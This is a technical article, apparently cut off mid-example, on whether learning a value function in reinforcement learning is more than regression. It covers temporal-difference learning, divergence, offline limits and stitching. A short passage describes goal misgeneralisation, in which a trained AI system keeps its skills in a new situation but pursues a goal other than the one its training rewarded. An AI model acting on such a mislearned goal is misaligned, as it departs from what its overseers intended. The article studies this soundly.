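# Is Learning a Value Function More Than Function Fitting? Learned Values and Rewards Inside and Outside Their Training Data

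## Values, rewards and function fitting: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect reward. At each step, a program called the agent is in some *state* (a position on a board, the readings of a robot's sensors, a half-written answer). It picks an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. The rule it uses to pick actions is its *policy*. In many tasks, most steps bring no reward. A chess program, for example, is rewarded only when it wins the game. The agent therefore needs an estimate of how much reward it will collect from its current state onward, and a *value function* provides that estimate.

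In practice a value function is usually a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts its weights until its outputs match target numbers. Statisticians have long done much the same thing and call it regression. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether learning a value function is more than regression, and what the network will predict in situations its data do not cover.

### A corridor with five squares

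The quantity to predict is the *return*, the sum of future rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines two value functions, both of which depend on the agent's policy. V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s, takes action a regardless of what the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on.

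In a longer version of a grid world that Murphy uses, an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a door at the right-hand end. Each step goes one square left or right, except that a step left from square 1 leaves the agent where it was. Stepping from square 5 through the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0. If γ is 0.9 and the policy is "always go right", then V(5) = 1, because the reward comes at once, and V(4) = 0.9, because it comes one step later. The value is multiplied by 0.9 again for each square further left.

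A step left from square 3 gives no reward and puts the agent on square 2, where the policy moves it right again. So Q(3, left) = 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561, compared with 0.81 for Q(3, right).

| Square | V if the agent always goes right (equal to Q for a step right) | Q for one step left, then always right | V if the agent tosses a coin at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6561 | 0.5905 | 0.174 |
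| 2 | 0.729 | 0.5905 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | 0.298 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.703 |

In the last column, the corridor, door and reward are the same and only the agent's behaviour differs. Because the agent wanders, the value of square 3 drops from 0.81 to about 0.30. The discount also affects the values, as Murphy shows by working through the extremes. With γ = 0, only the step into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, every step in either direction is worth the same, so the agent can no longer tell from the values which way to go.

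These numbers can also be calculated from the neighbouring square: V(3) = 0 + 0.9 × V(4). In general, the value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over any randomness. This rule, called the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm train one prediction towards a later one without waiting for the episode to end, which is known as *bootstrapping*.

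### Three things that go by the name of "learned values"

People also use "value function" to mean a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good an output is, usually after training on human comparisons between outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes the two by what they estimate. A reward model estimates how good a whole answer is, while a value function estimates how much reward remains from a given point. People can collect comparisons for a reward model once and keep them, whereas a value function's targets typically come from the current policy's attempts and change as the policy changes.

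In the corridor, a perfect reward model outputs 1 for the step through the door and 0 for every other step, but the value function is 0.6561 on square 1. An agent that looked one step ahead using only the reward model would have no reason to leave that square.

Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, though, as *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes. That paper reserves "reward model" for a model that predicts the immediate reward of a single reasoning step. The distinction is also less sharp for language models because their value functions often have γ = 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this makes them similar to a network that predicts at every word whether the finished answer will be correct.

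The goals a trained system acts on are what it would keep pursuing if its situation changed. Some writers equate these goals with a value function. The forum essay *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2 What Values May an AI Learn* describes a hypothetical chatbot with a separate *critic*, the network that estimates value, and treats whatever the critic scores highly as the system's goals. The essay acknowledges that current language models have no separate critic. A reader commented that training makes the critic a model of the reward signal rather than of the world, a caution that applies more widely.

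The corridor shows why the identification is risky. An agent that walks right from every square may be heading for the door, or it may just be heading right. The values in the table are correct on either reading. We could tell the two apart only by changing something, such as moving the door to the left-hand end. This ambiguity can lead to *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The identification rests on what Murphy calls the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected cumulative reward. He remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

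### What function fitting guarantees

Function fitting means adjusting a parameterised function until its outputs match given targets on given inputs. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes supervised learning this way, as taking example pairs of input and output and producing a function from one to the other. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with credit cards. The input is an applicant's age, income and credit history, and the target is the profit or loss from giving that person a card. The algorithm looks for the function with the smallest average error on past applicants, but the bank wants a small expected error over the distribution D from which its applicants come. Barto and Dietterich point out that common inputs count for more than rare ones in this expectation.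 A function can therefore be very wrong about one applicant in ten thousand and still have a small expected error.

Blumer and colleagues proved the classic theorem on when such fitting works in 1989. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate it for yes-or-no labels. Suppose the true rule is among those the learner considers, and draw m examples independently from D, with

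m ≥ (C · d / ε) · log(1 / (δε)).

Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of *new inputs drawn from D*. Halving ε requires a little over twice as many examples.

The italicised words state the key condition. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) illustrates how similar the data must be with the example of medical records of patients from the same demographic, from the same hospital, under the same protocol. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this condition the "contract" of supervised learning, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) still describes the classical theory this way.

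The guarantee can still hold, given more data, when use differs somewhat from training. Aaronson and colleagues define a ratio ρ that measures how much rarer an event can be in training than in use, counting only events that make up at least a fraction ε of use. If no such event is more than ten times rarer in training, ρ is at least 0.1, and somewhat more than ten times the data restores the guarantee. But if inputs that never occur in training make up at least ε of use, ρ is 0 and no amount of data restores it. Networks often do well on such inputs anyway, and the explanation has to come from some relation between the training conditions and the new ones rather than from the theorem.

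For large neural networks, even the guarantee about new examples from the same source as the training data is shaky because, as Aaronson and colleagues note, the networks' VC dimension is typically far too large for the number of training examples. Engineers instead hold some examples out of training and measure the error on those. This gives good evidence about further examples from the same source but, like the guarantee, doesn't cover examples from other sources.

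### Where value learning might be more than fitting

*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, from 1996, gives immediate rewards and state transitions, not values, as its examples of what "straightforward supervised learning" can handle. Barto and Dietterich say that one cannot, in general, convert a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one. The goal of fitting is a good match across D, while the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the single choice with the highest reward. They observe that a function could match the reward very poorly and still be all one needs, provided that it peaks in the right place. Conversely, a function could match almost everywhere and be useless because of one false peak.

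Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) take the other side in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds, since "optimized data" implies that the data are not fixed.

At each training step, a value-learning algorithm takes inputs and target numbers and adjusts the model's weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. This step is regression. If learning a value function is more than function fitting, the difference must lie in where the inputs and targets come from or in how the outputs are used.

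One possible difference from ordinary function fitting is that the targets are partly the network's own predictions. If the network currently puts square 4 at 0.5, the target for square 3 is 0.45. The true value is 0.81, so even a perfect fit to that target is wrong. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also presents a supervised-learning view of the subject, lists changing targets and errors that feed into later errors among the subject's difficulties.

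Value learning can also recombine experience. Suppose one recorded walk goes from square 1 to square 3 and stops there, while another starts on square 3 and goes out through the door. No recorded walk leads from square 1 to the reward, so fitting the observed returns gives square 1 a value of 0. Passing values back from neighbour to neighbour gives the correct value, 0.6561.

Finally, the agent acts on the output. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q determines which inputs the network receives next. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the sample distribution stays fixed while the learner tries different predictors. In reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed but the distribution changes with the policy. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation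 Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop in which the training data determine Q, Q guides the next policy, and that policy determines which states the agent visits. The new data can therefore differ from the old even when the environment has not changed.

The correct answers also change. When the coin-tossing agent in the corridor learns to walk right, the true value of square 3 rises from 0.30 to 0.81. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each one does not, from *concept shift*, in which the correct answers change. An agent that improves its policy can cause both at once.

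The two questions are therefore whether these features give a value function something that an ordinary fit to the same records would lack, and whether they make its predictions better or worse on inputs the records do not cover.

### Four ways for the data to run out

"Outside the data" covers several quite different situations. Think of somebody learning to drive.

The learner has had every lesson on dry summer roads and now meets black ice, an input unlike any seen before. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a numerical example. An agent trains in simulated worlds where either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test world with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 lies outside both ranges. According to the survey, there is no reason to expect a standard method to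 handle such a case correctly unless it uses prior knowledge or adapts during the test.

The learner may also have driven at night and in heavy rain, but never in heavy rain at night. The survey calls this kind of new combination of familiar conditions combinatorial interpolation. In the simulated worlds, an example would be friction and gravity both at 0.5. This case ought to be easier than black ice, but the agent has never seen the two quantities vary together, so it has had no chance to learn how they interact.

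Now suppose that in every lesson, whenever the light turned green, the car in front moved off. The learner could have picked up either "go on green" or "go when the car in front goes". Both rules produce the same driving until the car in front jumps a red light. The learner has seen moving cars and red lights before, but never the car in front moving off on red, so strictly speaking this too is an unseen combination. The difference is that the lessons support two rules equally well, and those rules now require opposite actions.

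Aaronson and colleagues give a version of this problem with pictures of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that does so when the pixel is red but swaps the labels when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well. They propose preferring rules that depend on few features, and they prove that such rules generalize to new distributions that match the training distribution on the features used by the true rule and the learned rule. This solves the pixel case but not the traffic light case, where each rule depends on exactly one feature.

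The last case covers inputs that are reached because something is maximising the learned score. These inputs may also be strange or newly combined, or may separate features that usually occur together. Suppose a satnav estimates travel times for every road in a county, using thousands of trips on the main roads and a handful on the farm tracks, and recommends the quickest route. Some of its estimates for the tracks will be too low by chance, and it is most likely to recommend those tracks. The driver then takes a slow track *because* its estimate was wrong, whereas a driver who chose roads at random would seldom run into the error.

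The bank's credit formula can fail in a similar way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) observes that customers who know a model is scoring them may rearrange their finances to suit it, until it no longer works. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) calls such a shift *endogenous*, meaning that it arises from the learner's own actions rather than from outside, like a change of season. In value learning, the agent's own policy does the maximising that the customers do at the bank, and it does so at every step. If the corridor agent's network sets Q(1, left) to 2, the agent will keep walking into the wall. As long as it learns from those steps, the lack of reward lowers the estimate. If it learns only from a fixed record in which nobody ever stepped left from square 1, nothing in the data corrects the estimate.

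## Learning a value from its own later predictions

When the corridor agent that always goes right steps from square 3 to square 4, an algorithm can set the target for square 3 in two ways. *Monte Carlo learning* waits until the agent goes through the door and uses the observed return, 0.81. Bootstrapping, also known as *temporal-difference* (TD) learning, sets the target immediately from the network's current prediction for square 4. That prediction was 0.5, which gave a target of 0.45.

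For a value function with weights w and a step size α, the two updates are

Monte Carlo: w ← w + α · [G − V(s)] · ∇V(s)

TD: w ← w + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] · ∇V(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and the gradient ∇V(s) lists how much V(s) changes for a small change in each weight. Both rules move the prediction for s towards a target and differ only in that target. G is a recorded number that stays the same when the weights change, while the TD target contains V(s′), which is computed from the same weights and so changes with them.

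The TD rule also treats γV(s′) as a constant when it computes a step, so no gradient flows through the target, even though the step can change V(s′). This makes sense in the corridor, where information about the reward has to travel backwards from the door, so the value of square 3 should move towards the value of square 4, and not the other way round. But Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, point out that TD steps do not follow the gradient of any fixed measure of error. If they did, differentiating the step would give a symmetric matrix, and it usually doesn't. The standard argument that training steadily reduces one fixed measure of error therefore doesn't apply.

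Monte Carlo learning does not have this complication. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) analyses it as least-squares regression with noisy labels, and the paper's error bound also applies to regression problems without rewards. Under this bound, the amount of data needed depends on how much information one state's value gives about the values of others. A lookup table stores a separate number for each state, so one state's value gives no information about the others, and the data needed grow in proportion to the number of states.

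Conversely, one can treat regression as a kind of TD learning. *An MRP Formulation for Supervised Learning* (Pan, Wen and colleagues, 2024) treats ordinary labeled examples as states that the learner moves between. It defines the reward as r = y − γy′, where y is the current example's label and y′ is the next example's label. The TD target is then y − γy′ + γV(x′), where x′ is the next example. With γ = 0 the target is y, so ordinary regression is a special case of this TD rule.

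With γ above 0, the target is wrong whenever V(x′) differs from y′, but TD can still learn the same function as least squares. Pan and colleagues prove that the two methods share the same smallest-weight solution if the function is linear, no example's features are a combination of the others', and the learner keeps returning to every example. In their test with 100 examples, the two methods' weights were practically identical once there were 110 features. Identical weights also give identical predictions on new inputs, so in this setting bootstrapping doesn't change the final function. But when they arranged the transitions so that the learner never arrived at one of the examples, the two solutions differed.

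Many algorithms mix the two targets. An *n-step return* adds up n observed rewards and the network's prediction for the state reached after them. TD(λ) averages returns of all lengths, with λ = 0 giving the one-step TD target and λ = 1 the Monte Carlo target. Some recent systems use only the Monte Carlo target, which makes learning the value function ordinary regression. For example, *T1* (2026), which trains language models to work in a computer terminal, sets both γ and λ to 1.

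### Does the circular process settle?

With a lookup table, errors shrink as they pass from state to state, because an error of 1 in the next state's value puts an error of only γ into the target. Kaelbling (1996), in *Delayed Reward*, notes that this guarantee disappears once the function generalises, because updating one state's value then changes the values of others.

The best-known positive result concerns functions that are linear in a fixed set of features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD converges for such functions if the data come from following the very policy whose value it estimates, which is called *on-policy* learning. Bhandari and colleagues give the accompanying bound on the error:

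‖V_TD − V‖ ≤ (1 / √(1 − γ²)) · ‖V_best − V‖

V is the true value function, V_best is the closest function of this form to V, and the bars denote the root-mean-square error, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. Given enough data, Monte Carlo learning reaches V_best. TD's error can be larger than V_best's, by a factor of at most 2.3 when γ is 0.9 and about 7 when γ is 0.99. For example, if V_best is off by 0.02, TD's answer at γ = 0.99 could be off by as much as 0.14. If the features can express V exactly, both errors are zero.

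Convergence can also be slow. Bhandari and colleagues compare an idealised, noise-free version of TD with a hypothetical algorithm that is given the values TD converges to and moves directly towards them. The worst-case bound on TD's squared error is larger by a factor of 4/(1 − γ)², which is 40,000 at γ = 0.99.

### A prediction that runs away

If the data do not come from following the policy, even a single weight can grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. There are two states, and the agent always moves from the first to the second. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The value function has one weight, w, and predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second.

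Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and w = 1, and update only on the move from the first state to the second. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the prediction is 1, so w rises by 0.1 × 0.8, to 1.08. That also raises the prediction for the second state, to 2.16, and the next target is 1.944. The network is chasing a target that it pushes away with every step. Each update multiplies w by

1 + α(2γ − 1) = 1.08,

and after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

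Any of three changes would prevent this. With Monte Carlo targets, the observed return is 0, so every update multiplies w by 0.9. With a separate number for each state, the first state's value moves to 0.9 times the second's and stops there. The third change is to update states as often as the policy visits them. Suppose the agent usually stays in the second state for a while after reaching it. On each step there, the prediction is 2w and the target is 1.8w, so the update multiplies w by 0.96. With ten of these steps per arrival, the combined factor is 1.08 × 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.72, and w shrinks towards its correct value. Updating the two states equally often is not enough, because 1.08 × 0.96 is still above 1.

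Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and *off-policy* learning (learning about one policy from data that another produced) the "deadly triad". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another small example, Baird's counterexample, in which the value function is again linear, so instability does not require a deep network. But the convergence guarantee above covers only linear functions, and *Learning to Play* adds that two of the three ingredients may be enough to cause instability.

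Researchers disagreed early on about how much this matters in practice. *Delayed Reward* recounts that Boyan and Moore published simple tasks on which value errors grew arbitrarily large, and that Sutton then got learning to converge on modified versions of the same tasks. Sutton had changed several things at once. One change was to sample states along the paths an agent actually took, whereas Boyan and Moore had sampled them uniformly. Kaelbling suspected this change was particularly important. A year later, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem supported that suspicion for linear functions.

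Deep Q-networks (DQN), which first learned to play Atari video games in 2013, combine all three parts of the triad. They learn Q with the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. This target estimates the value of always taking the action that looks best, whatever the agent did when it collected the data. They also train on stored transitions from older policies. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called predictions above 100, which had to be wrong, *soft divergence*.

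It occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Predictions often shot past a million, but then they usually came back below 100, and in no run did they grow without bound. Each ingredient of the triad affected how often plain Q-learning diverged in this sense:

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten observed rewards before bootstrapping instead of one | 94% | 21% |
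| Larger network | 53% | 67% |
| Replaying surprising transitions much more often than others | 52% | 77% |

Larger networks were more likely to produce absurd values. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that a larger network could keep states apart, as a lookup table does. But the best-scoring runs also used the larger networks, so the higher risk didn't make size a bad choice overall. Runs with soft divergence generally played worse, though some played reasonably well with values around 1,000, presumably because the values still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

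A common remedy is to compute V(s′) with a *target network*, a copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that using a target network and correcting the upward bias from taking a maximum each made soft divergence much rarer. But a target network doesn't prevent divergence in the two-state example. While the copy stays fixed, w moves towards 1.8 times the copy's weight. If w reaches that value before each refresh, the error still grows by a factor of 1.8 per refresh, though more slowly per update than without the target network.

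### What a fixed record leaves undecided

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that in general no algorithm can learn values from a fixed record as reliably as regression learns labels. The trouble therefore extends beyond the particular update rule discussed so far.

The learner has two advantages that would be ample for ordinary regression. First, it has only two candidate value functions to choose between, and one of them is guaranteed to be the true one. Second, the record includes every state-action pair that any policy can reach, and no pair is more than 16 times as frequent under a policy as it is in the record. In ordinary regression, a mismatch of that size can raise the expected squared error at most sixteenfold.

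Their construction is easier to follow as a building. From the lobby, the agent takes door 1 or door 2. Door 2 leads to a room chosen at random from those that connect to it, and from there the agent goes on to either a prize worth 1 or nothing. The other rooms are unreachable from the lobby. They lead either to nothing or to a place Z, whose reward never appears in the record. The record consists of single steps, including steps from every room in equal numbers, and doesn't mark which rooms are reachable. There are two possible buildings:

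| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms behind door 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from such a room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from any other room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of recorded steps from rooms that lead to the prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Door 1 is worth as much as a 3/8 chance of the prize, so the agent should take it in building A and take door 2 in building B. But the overall shares in the record are the same for both buildings. The learner can tell them apart only by seeing steps from the same room more than once, and with many rooms that takes many steps. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. Since the number of states can be arbitrarily large, no fixed amount of data is enough.

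An agent that could walk through door 2 and observe the returns could estimate their average in a modest number of attempts, however many rooms there were. That is an ordinary statistical problem. The fixed record contains only separate steps, not returns, so the learner must use those steps to reconstruct the targets that a regression problem would supply. The theorem applies to every algorithm, whether or not it bootstraps, so bootstrapping cannot be the cause of the difficulty.

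A second theorem in the same work does without the unreachable rooms and uses data that real policies could have produced. The number of samples must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially in another quantity, such as the constant that measures coverage. The bounds also hold for a learner that only has to estimate the value of one given policy. They assume that the data consist of separate steps, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether whole trajectories would help.

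Stronger assumptions remove the barrier. One is *completeness*, which requires that putting any candidate function into the Bellman target produces a function that is also among the candidates. Regression doesn't need this because its targets don't depend on the learner's current guess. A bootstrapping algorithm fits a series of provisional targets before the final one, and it can go wrong if it cannot represent them. In the building, completeness would require a list of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of rooms. Deterministic transitions also avoid the problem, which is somewhat reassuring for games and simulators.

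*The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation (2023)* reaches a related result for linear functions that cannot express the true values exactly. In most of the settings it covers, the least-squares form of TD achieves the smallest possible ratio of its error to the error of the best available linear function, and where that ratio is infinite, it is infinite for every other estimator too.

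### Errors that all states share

Even when TD converges to the right values, it learns them in an unusual order. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a lookup table under a fixed policy. Let e be the list of errors, one for each state. If the algorithm updates all states continuously, Monte Carlo learning reduces each error in proportion to its size:

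de/dt = −e, so e shrinks as exp(−t).

Under TD, the error in the next state's value enters the target as well. Write P for the operation that replaces each state's entry by its average over the next states. The rewards cancel, because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation, and what remains is

de/dt = −(e − γPe).

Now take a pattern of errors that P merely multiplies by some number λ (an eigenvector of P, in the language of linear algebra, and unrelated to the λ of TD(λ)). For such a pattern Pe = λe, and the error shrinks as

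exp(−t(1 − γλ)).

With γ = 0.99, the rates differ enormously:

| Pattern of error | λ | Rate under TD | Time for TD to halve it | Time for Monte Carlo to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every state | 1 | 0.01 | 69 | 0.69 |
| Changes sign at every step | −1 | 1.99 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

This happens because TD compares each prediction with a target based on the next prediction, so an error that both share mostly cancels. If every prediction is too high by 0.5, the target is too high by 0.495, and the discrepancy in a single update is only 0.005. If the errors alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 from one prediction to the next, the target is off by 0.495 in the opposite direction, and the discrepancy is 0.995.

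For a lookup table this affects only speed, but for a neural network it may also affect predictions in new states. Ordinary regression with smooth functions tends to pick up the broad pattern first and the fine detail later, which is one reason stopping training early often helps. TD supplies its targets in nearly the reverse order. Early targets contain sharp differences between neighbouring states, and the broad pattern that would carry over to new states arrives late. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting such targets teaches a network to treat states separately. The formula is a proof only for the lookup table, so the claim about networks needs to be tested with measurements.

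### Updates that stay where they are

To measure it, Lyle and colleagues took a trained network and a set of recorded transitions. They performed one training step on a single transition, recorded how the prediction changed in every state of the set, and repeated this for each transition. These changes form a matrix. With a lookup table, each step changes only one entry, so the matrix has full rank. If the value function had a single weight, every step would change the predictions in the same pattern, and the rank would be 1. They call an approximate version of this rank the *update rank*.

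In DQN agents on Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank rose during training until the updates resembled those of a lookup table. The networks generalized less between states than they had with their initial random weights. Without rewards, the rank stayed low, as the theory predicts. Lyle and colleagues also studied ProcGen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, using an algorithm with separate networks for the critic and policy. The critic had the higher update rank early in training in every game, although both networks learned from the same gameplay.

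In the two-state example, w diverged because updating the value of one state also changed the value of the other. A network that behaves like a lookup table is less likely to diverge this way, but it is worse at predicting values in states it hasn't seen.

One remedy is *distillation*. After training, the researchers fitted a new network to the outputs of the finished one, so the targets no longer moved. On Atari, networks distilled from learned values chose more consistent actions when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens together. On ProcGen, they distilled policies rather than values and tested them on new levels, so these results concern value functions only indirectly. The copies did at least as well as the originals, with significant gains in several games. Still, a copy can generalize better than the original without seeing any additional data, which suggests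 that some of the damage comes from how the original was trained.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, tried to compare value learning with supervised learning on the same material. They trained ordinary classifiers on two collections of labelled pictures, then turned each picture into a game. The agent sees an 8-by-8-pixel window, moves it to uncover more of the picture, and can name the object at any time. An episode ends with a correct answer or after 20 steps. The agents used the same network designs as the classifiers. For each network, they measured *interference*, the inner product of the gradients for two inputs, which is large when a step on one input also changes the output for the other. They compared this with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between performance on training pictures and on new ones.

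Classifiers with more interference had a larger gap, with a correlation above 0.9 over all runs. For the value-learning agents, given enough training pictures, the correlation was strongly negative, so the networks that kept inputs apart did worse on new pictures. This difference could come from bootstrapping or from values being continuous quantities, since classification involves neither.

Bengio and colleagues therefore added two regression tasks, one on a robot arm and one on California house prices. When they pooled training sets of all sizes, the correlation was weakly negative for both regression and value learning, and they remark that value learning seems to behave like regression there. At fixed amounts of data, the regression tasks sometimes looked more like classification. The amount of training data also explained most of the gap in nearly all experiments, regardless of interference.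 So part of the contrast is between classification and regression, but we can't tell how much from these correlations alone.

A more direct test varies only the amount of bootstrapping. Bengio and colleagues trained value functions on recorded play of the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, using TD(λ) with different settings of λ. The closer λ was to 1, the less the targets relied on the network's own predictions, and the more the gradients at neighbouring moments agreed. When these gradients agree, learning the value of one moment also helps with the moments around it.

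### A different loss and larger critics

In much of deep learning, larger networks trained on more data reliably do better. For a long time, value functions did not follow this pattern. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) kept bootstrapping but changed how the network fits its targets.

Their preferred method divides the range of possible values into bins. Suppose the TD target, still computed as r + γV(s′), is 0.45. The method draws a narrow bell curve around 0.45 and calculates how much of it falls into each bin, typically covering about six of them. The network outputs a probability for each bin instead of a single number, and is trained to match these proportions using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Its value prediction is the average of the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities.

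This small change brought large gains over squared error. Performance rose by about 30% on single Atari games with networks made of several expert modules, by 40% on the word game Wordle, and by 67% on a simulated robot that picks up kitchen objects. More tellingly, the advantage grew with network size. On many variants of the game Asteroids, critics trained with squared error became much worse when the network grew from medium-sized to 44 million parameters, while those trained with the classification loss improved slightly. When a single network learned 40 Atari games from recorded play, performance with squared error stopped improving well before the largest network, of 80 million parameters, while performance with the classification loss kept improving.

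Newer work has found other obstacles to making critics larger, and ways around some of them. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested critics on simulated running tasks. At 33 million and 139 million parameters, most ordinary, densely connected designs did far worse than at the default size, and some collapsed. The best remedy was to use only some of the connections and keep changing which ones during training. This worked most steadily with more modern network designs. *TQL* (2026) traces the poor results of large critics built from transformers, the type of network behind language models, to a collapse in the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Preventing that collapse lets larger critics improve.

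Other designs restrain the critic's weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes BRO, which combines a strong penalty on large weights with many training steps per observation, and SimbaV2, which holds features and weights to a fixed length. Both get better results from larger critics, but the paper reports that overfitting and instability remain. Larger critics can also help in new situations. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL? (2025)* ran experiments on combining separate experiences and found that larger critics narrowed the generalisation gap under both TD and Monte Carlo learning.

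### Bootstrapping, or the way it was done?

If squared error and network design account for so much, perhaps some weaknesses attributed to bootstrapping come from how it is implemented. Farebrother and colleagues ran several experiments that help separate the effects of bootstrapping from those of its implementation.

Moving targets can harm plain regression even without bootstrapping. In one experiment, a network learned to assign numbers to pictures, and the target numbers were all raised several times during training, as the values of an improving agent would rise. Networks trained with squared error gradually lost their ability to fit the new targets, while those trained with a classification loss kept more of it.

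Another experiment kept bootstrapping but held the policy fixed. Its targets used the next recorded action instead of the action with the highest predicted value, which Q-learning would have used. Most of the classification loss's advantage disappeared. It also disappeared in ordinary Atari training when the researchers removed the randomness from the games. The classification loss therefore seems to help mainly by handling noisy targets and targets that shift with the policy.

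An experiment by Bengio and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks on recorded expert play from three Atari games and checked whether a training update on one moment also reduced the error at moments shortly before and after it. It did when the targets were Monte Carlo returns, and also when they were one-step targets, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with Q taken from an accurate network that was no longer changing. When the network supplied its own targets, the benefit to neighbouring moments was less than a tenth as large. The one-step target evidently does harm only when the predictions inside it are still wrong and still changing.

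Instability also depends heavily on the details. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) asked under what conditions an update to a deep network still brings predictions closer together, as it does in a lookup table. The algorithm they designed from the answer learned stably on standard simulated robots without target networks or the other usual safeguards, and performed near or above the best methods of the time.

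One remaining weakness is that errors shared by every state are corrected slowly. This happens even in a lookup table with exact targets, a fixed policy and no noise, so neither the network nor the loss can be responsible. An n-step return speeds up the correction because it multiplies the shared error in the target by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, using ten observed rewards raises the rate of correction from 0.01 to about 0.096. This fits the much lower rate of soft divergence that van Hasselt and colleagues saw with ten-step returns. However, a longer return reflects what one policy happened to do over more steps of a single attempt, which leaves less freedom to combine that attempt with others.

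## Joining pieces of experience that were never seen together

Researchers use the term *stitching* for combining separate attempts, as with the two recorded walks in the corridor. It is the strongest candidate for something value learning does that regression does not.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, point out that people use the word "stitching" for several abilities. These include picking out a short route that is rare in the data, evaluating a policy other than the one that collected the data, and finding a route between two states that never occur in the same recording. Ghugare and colleagues study the last of these. More data would contain more examples of a rare route, but it can't substitute for this ability, because none of the data-collecting policies takes the route the learner has to find.

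### A pair of states that never occurs

Their example has five states and two actions, up and right. One policy starts in state 2 and goes up twice, through state 3 to state 5. Another starts in state 1 and goes right twice, through state 3 to state 4. An agent that enters state 4 or 5 stays there. At test time, the agent has to get from state 2 to state 4, which it can do by going up and then right. No recorded walk contains both states, and recording more walks from these two policies would not produce one that does.

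Here the value function takes the goal as an extra input, and entering the goal earns a reward of 1. With state 4 as the goal and γ = 0.9, TD works backwards along 4 → 3 → 2:

Q(3, right) = 1, because the step enters state 4

Q(3, up) = 0, because the agent gets stuck in state 5

Q(2, up) = 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9

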